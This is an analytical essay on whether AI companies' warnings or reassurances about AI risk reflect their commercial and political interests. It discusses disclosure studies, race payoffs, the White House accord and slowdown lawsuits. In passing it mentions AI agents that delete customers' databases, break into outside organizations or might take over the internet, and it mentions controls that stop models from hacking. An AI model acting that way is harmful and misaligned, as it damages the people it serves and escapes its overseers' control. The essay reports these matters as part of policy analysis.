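| Meta | Advertising; it also develops AI models, some of which anyone can download | No industry-wide slowdown | A slowdown could leave it behind the leaders | It delayed its Muse model |
| Dataiku | Business software for managing AI | Companies have too little control over their agents | Worried executives buy its software | Nearly half the executives it surveyed had caught an agent before it did harm |

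Every position in the table could help the company that holds it. But almost any position could be made to look profitable, and companies that sell similar things disagree. Meta develops advanced models, as OpenAI and Anthropic do, yet Zuckerberg sides with Huang. Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis publicly agreed with Amodei's September proposals, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). Google sells models, business software and the use of its own chips, so you couldn't predict its side from its products alone.

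Commercial interests can't be the whole explanation, because people with no AI product to sell disagree too. Geoffrey Hinton fears a catastrophe, AI as Normal Technology presents a cautiously optimistic view of control, and Gebru and Bender think talk of rogue models distracts from what companies do.

Companies also have political interests. Trump used to criticize Meta for suspending his accounts after the attack on the Capitol in January 2021. During his second term, Meta has settled his lawsuit over the suspensions, ended its fact-checking rules and hired executives friendly to him, according to 凤凰网's *黄仁勋等科技领袖私下游说Anthropic CEO 质疑AI警告过于极端* (2026). Zuckerberg may oppose a slowdown partly because the White House does.

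### The charge against each side

Critics of Anthropic and OpenAI say warnings about AI risks benefit established developers. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection and competition agency, has warned against letting companies use safety concerns to lobby for rules that create an anticompetitive "moat", according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

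Regulation can protect large companies from smaller competitors because some compliance costs are the same for every company. If a new law required $20 million a year in audits and paperwork, a company with $20 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.1% of its revenue on them, while a company with $100 million would spend 20%. The Chinese state newspaper China Daily made a similar accusation about countries, comparing the proposed slowdown to a club that writes its membership rules before announcing the guest list, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*.

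Supporters of regulation can reply that a law doesn't have to cover small companies. For example, California's duty to report safety incidents applies only to developers of the most advanced models. A good test of the charge is whom a company's proposal would cover. Amodei's waiting period would mostly bind the leading developers, including Anthropic. But this answers only half of the charge, because a rule that slows every developer equally also keeps the leader ahead.

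The opposite charge is that chip suppliers benefit from reassuring people about AI. The Vietnamese newspaper Kiến Thức points out that Huang put the chance of the world ending by 2030 at "0%" while Nvidia was profiting enormously from demand for AI chips. If laboratories trained fewer large models, they would probably order fewer chips.

Huang's defenders can reply that Nvidia also has a lot to lose from unsafe AI, because after a serious disaster governments might restrict the data centers that buy its chips. This is a fair point about disasters that would quickly be blamed on AI, but it is less reassuring about harms that build up slowly or fall on people who never buy chips.

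### What a motive can and can't show

For decades, tobacco companies denied that smoking causes lung cancer. They had an obvious motive, but researchers showed that the denial was false by comparing smokers with nonsmokers, not by studying the companies' accounts. Drug companies have a similar motive to claim that their drugs work, and many of those drugs do work. Regulators deal with this conflict of interest by requiring trials.

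A little probability makes the point more exactly. Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that some danger is real, and then a company warns you about it. Let a be the chance that the company would give this warning if the danger were real, and b the chance that it would give it anyway. After the warning, the probability that the danger is real should be

P = 0.1a / (0.1a + 0.9b)

If the company profits from warnings and would give one 90% of the time whether or not the danger is real, P is still 10%, because the warning is no evidence for or against the danger. If the company would warn you 90% of the time when the danger is real and 30% of the time when it isn't, P rises to 25%. The same reasoning applies to reassurance, so Nvidia's profits are a reason to give Huang's reassurances less weight, but not to think he is wrong.

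Evidence that outsiders can check doesn't depend on anyone's word, so AISI's test results would be just as informative even if Anthropic's warnings were pure marketing. But companies hold most of the records of what their agents do, and a company can mislead people by choosing what to leave out, even if everything it says is true.

### What large companies say about AI risks

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) at MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, studied what companies leave out of their public documents. Their paper, *Unmitigated?*, covers 200 listed companies, including the 100 largest in the world by market value and 100 chosen at random from the next 900.

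The researchers searched the companies' websites in January and February 2026 and used an AI agent to look for anything they had missed. In June they emailed the companies they could reach to ask for corrections, and 16 replied. The final set contained 539 documents, including an annual report from every company. A language model compared relevant passages with the list of 24 AI risks used in the team's Delphi study, and a person checked every result. To count as acknowledging a risk, a company only had to recognize that the risk existed or was relevant, even if it described no response.

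Of the 100 largest companies, 32% acknowledged none of the 24 risks. Among the largest 1,000, an estimated 62% acknowledged none, with a 95% interval of 54% to 70%. This estimate combines the 100 largest companies with 100 chosen at random from the other 900, each of which counts nine times because it represents nine companies. The published figures imply that 68 of the 100 largest companies and 35 of the 100 randomly chosen ones acknowledged at least one risk. The estimated share that acknowledged at least one is therefore (68 + 9 × 35)/1,000, or 38%, which leaves 62% that acknowledged none.

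The table compares some of the results with the judgment of the experts in the Delphi study.

| Risk | Largest 100 companies that acknowledged it | Among the experts' five most severe |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 41% | No |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 35% | Yes |
| Fraud and scams | 29% | No |
| False information | 16% | Yes |
| Dangerous capabilities | 4% | Yes |
| Misalignment | 2% | No |
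| Harm from interacting agents | 1% | No |
| A race to release AI | 0% | Yes |
| Centralization of power | 0% | Yes |

Across the whole list, there was no clear relationship between severity and acknowledgment (correlation −0.16, 95% interval −0.54 to 0.28). Companies were more likely to mention a risk if the experts considered their sector vulnerable to it. Even so, companies in sectors rated "extremely vulnerable" to a risk failed to acknowledge it 77% of the time.

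The 100 largest companies included 13 developers of general-purpose AI, such as Alphabet and Meta. Eleven of them (85%) acknowledged discrimination as a risk, but only two (15%) acknowledged misalignment. Because the group is so small, one more company acknowledging misalignment would have raised that figure to 23%.

Saeri and colleagues cite earlier research in which companies tended to report risks to their own finances and neglect risks to the public. Their results fit this pattern fairly well. A biased hiring system can bring lawsuits against the company that uses it, whereas everyone shares the harm from a race to release AI. Misalignment fits less well, because an agent that deletes customers' databases is also bad for business. Perhaps companies didn't yet see misalignment as a serious business risk, since the researchers collected most of the documents months before the attack on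 Hugging Face became public.

A company's silence about a risk also doesn't prove that it is doing nothing about it. Of the 100 largest companies, 71 described some measure to reduce AI risks but only 68 acknowledged any of the 24 risks on the list, so at least three described precautions without naming a listed risk. And a company may acknowledge a risk without acting on it.

The study omits OpenAI and Anthropic because their shares were not publicly traded, and this is its most important gap for this dispute. None of the 100 largest companies acknowledged the danger of a race to release AI, but Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written two essays about it. The study therefore provides a lot of evidence about large companies in general but very little about those that give the most prominent warnings.

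The researchers also had a possible conflict of interest. Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design, and some of MIT FutureTech's other funders are among the 200 companies. The researchers report that no funder influenced the results, and they have published their data so others can check.

### When caution is expensive

Competition can make a company act against its own judgment. In the earlier example of two rival companies, each prefers both slowing down (10 points each) to both racing (−50 points each). But each scores 20 points more by racing than by slowing down, whatever the other does. The table repeats those invented numbers and adds a law that imposes an expected penalty of 30 points on a company that races.

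| What one company does | What its rival does | Its result without the law | Its result with the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slows down | Slows down | 10 | 10 |
| Races | Slows down | 30 | 0 |
| Slows down | Races | −70 | −70 |
| Races | Races | −50 | −80 |

Under the law, each company does better by slowing down, whatever its rival does, so both slow down and neither pays a penalty. Any expected penalty above 20 points would have this effect. But if inspectors caught only one offender in ten, the fine itself would need to exceed 200 points, twice what a company gains by winning the race.

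Without a law like this, a company that promises to slow down alone risks the worst result in the table. Anthropic used to make such a promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous models. It committed to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. A new version of the policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

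Anthropic reasoned that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace, and careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research on the most advanced models.

The main question is whether a pause by one company makes the world safer. In the invented example it does, because the chance of a catastrophe is 10% when both companies race and 7% when only one does. Anthropic's reasoning implies that the chance could be higher than 10% when only one races, since the less careful company would be in front. If that's right, dropping the pledge was good for the public as well as for Anthropic; otherwise, Anthropic protected its market position by exposing other people to more risk. We can't tell which is true from Anthropic's explanation, because a company that cared only about profit could have given the same one.

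Anthropic's decision in November to delay its next model is slightly better evidence, but it doesn't show what the company would do if it were behind its competitors.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI. *Hindustan Times* and others published the terms of the one-page document. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, it asks each company for four things:

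- **Internal controls.** The company monitors what its models can do and prevents them from hacking other systems.
- **An internal team.** Its staff check that the controls work and fix any problems.
- **An outside auditor.** An independent organization makes the same check.
- **A board committee.** Independent directors receive both sets of findings and oversee the controls.

Zuckerberg wrote the first draft of the pact. NDTV's *How State Dinner Chat Led To Big Tech's New AI Pact* (2026), citing Semafor, reports that he had discussed AI regulation with House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner for China's president the week before. He then spoke to Huang, who helped persuade the other companies. *‘This is a start’* (Stan, 2026) reports that Microsoft and Amazon attended the White House meeting but didn't sign.

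The companies were less united than they looked. In a smaller meeting that day, Huang and other executives asked Amodei why he described AI's dangers in such extreme terms, and he replied that it was important to be honest. The Wall Street Journal got this account from unnamed people, and Stan (2026) notes in *Jensen Huang questioned Dario Amodei’s AI warnings at the White House* that her publication hasn't verified it.

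Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had earlier backed a plan for a self-regulatory body for the industry. The plan failed after Huang, Zuckerberg and Musk objected that it would give too much influence to companies that already dominate the market, according to Infobae's *Los líderes tecnológicos confrontan al CEO de Anthropic por sus advertencias* (2026). The objection may have been sincere, but it also suited their companies, which hadn't backed the plan.

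The accord requires little of its signatories, who already take some of these steps in some form or had promised to, according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no formal means of enforcement. In terms of the table above, the expected penalty is zero, so the accord does not make racing less attractive.

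The accord now has deadlines. On December 3, the White House announced that the companies had agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by the end of 2026. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027, and will "aim" to have a board committee review compliance by the same date, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

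*Incumbent Advantage*, from the opinion newsletter AI Central, argues that the accord is another barrier to competition. It argues that the signatories already have the staff and procedures the accord describes, while smaller developers would have to build them from scratch if Congress later turned the accord into law. The accord does mention that its steps might eventually become law. But Huang and Zuckerberg promoted it, and they had accused the leading laboratories of seeking too much power. The charge also depends on a law that doesn't exist yet and could exempt small companies.

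### Sued for slowing down and for not slowing down

On September 18, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in federal court in California. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow development, which would make subscriptions less valuable. According to Huamani, the plaintiffs rely mainly on what happened on September 12, when Amodei published his essay and the leaders of the other companies responded that they agreed. The plaintiffs also cite the July letter from AI employees as an early sign of coordination.

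The case relies on Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Companies don't break this law by independently making the same decision, so a court would have to decide whether a series of public statements amounted to an agreement. The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down by itself, but they object to what they call a "shortcut", in which collective restraint replaces each company's own responsibility.

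Antitrust law conflicts with the case for a slowdown because companies in a price-fixing cartel face the same incentives as those in the payoff table. Two airlines would both earn more if both charged high fares, but each gains by undercutting the other. The law forbids them to agree on fares because passengers benefit from the competition. An agreement to slow AI might likewise save the companies money at their customers' expense, but unlike high fares, it might also protect the public from a disaster.

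Amodei had anticipated this problem and, in his essay, asked the government for a narrow waiver so that companies could discuss safety. Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption before working to show the public that its models were safe, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

The case is still at an early stage. SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the other companies and send its part to private arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed in October (Koenig 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). By November 16, the judge had refused to separate the claims (Mathur-Ashton 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). That ruling doesn't decide whether the companies made an illegal agreement.

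Four nonprofit groups, including Public Citizen, want the opposite. In November they sued the same four companies and Meta in a California state court, asking a judge to stop all five from developing or releasing new models. They claim the companies endanger public health and interfere with people's property, including their computers. Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building* also reports that Anthropic plans to sell shares to the public, at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. It will then have many more investors who want it to grow, but also more legal duties to tell them about its risks.

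### Laws that could change the incentives

Disclosure can change what a company does even if the law requires nothing else. When Britain made listed companies report their greenhouse gas emissions, those companies cut them by about 8% relative to similar European companies, according to research cited by Saeri and colleagues. Publishing the figures presumably made high emissions more embarrassing or more expensive. Nobody knows whether AI companies would react the same way, and emissions are much easier to measure than misalignment.

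Existing AI laws mostly require companies to report to governments rather than to the public. In California, developers of the most advanced models must report critical safety incidents to a state agency, but the reports are confidential, so customers can't use them to choose a safer product. The European Union requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to its AI Office. Separate EU rules for high-risk uses of AI won't apply until December 2027 or later.

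Confidential reports still have some value because they help officials find out about incidents that a company would prefer to hide, which makes the company more likely to be caught. But the expected penalty also depends on the size of the fine, and California's is at most $1 million per violation. That won't much deter a company that expects billions of dollars from its next model, though the company may worry more about its reputation.

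Saeri and colleagues propose public reporting in three tiers. Every large company would report on a few common risks, such as AI-enabled cyberattacks. Each would then add the risks its sector is vulnerable to, and those it is responsible for because of its role in AI. A bank that uses agents would therefore report on cyberattacks, fraud and harm from interacting agents. It would also have to say which precaution addresses which risk, something companies rarely do now.

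Politicians in Washington are moving in different directions. The White House has proposed a national framework that would override state AI laws, which could include California's. AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), an entry in a database of AI policy, still listed it as a proposal in July. But the FTC is investigating several AI companies, and the administration has set up a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials. The group must report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days of its creation on October 4, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The report is therefore due around the start of February 2027.

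### How to tell interest from judgment

Actions that cost a company money are better evidence of its beliefs than essays are, because a company that didn't believe its own warnings would have little reason to give up sales over them. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is therefore decent evidence that it takes the danger seriously. The evidence is weaker because outsiders don't know how much the decision cost, and shelving a product that customers wouldn't have trusted costs much less than shelving a successful one.

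Other companies could provide similar evidence. Nvidia could refuse to supply a large customer it considered unsafe, as Huang promised. Anthropic could pause while a rival was ahead, which its February policy no longer requires.

Forecasts are another test, as long as people record them in advance and attach probabilities. One way to grade a forecast is the Brier score, which is

(p − x)²

where p is the forecast probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. If the world still exists at the end of 2030, Huang's forecast of 0% will score 0, and someone who said 10% will score 0.01. The difference is too small to show who had the better judgment. Amodei's warning that agents could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months of September 2026 is even harder to grade, because he gave no probability.

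Questions about smaller and more frequent events would work better. Suppose a supporter of a slowdown gives a 70% chance that one of the six companies' agents will break into an outside organization in the first half of 2027, and a supporter of containment gives 20%. If a break-in happens, the supporter of a slowdown scores 0.09 and the supporter of containment scores 0.64. If none happens, they score 0.49 and 0.04 respectively. One result could be luck, but 20 or 30 such questions would begin to show whose view of agents is more accurate, whatever they sell. The six companies could publish their answers before the accord's auditors start work, when nobody knows what the audits will find.
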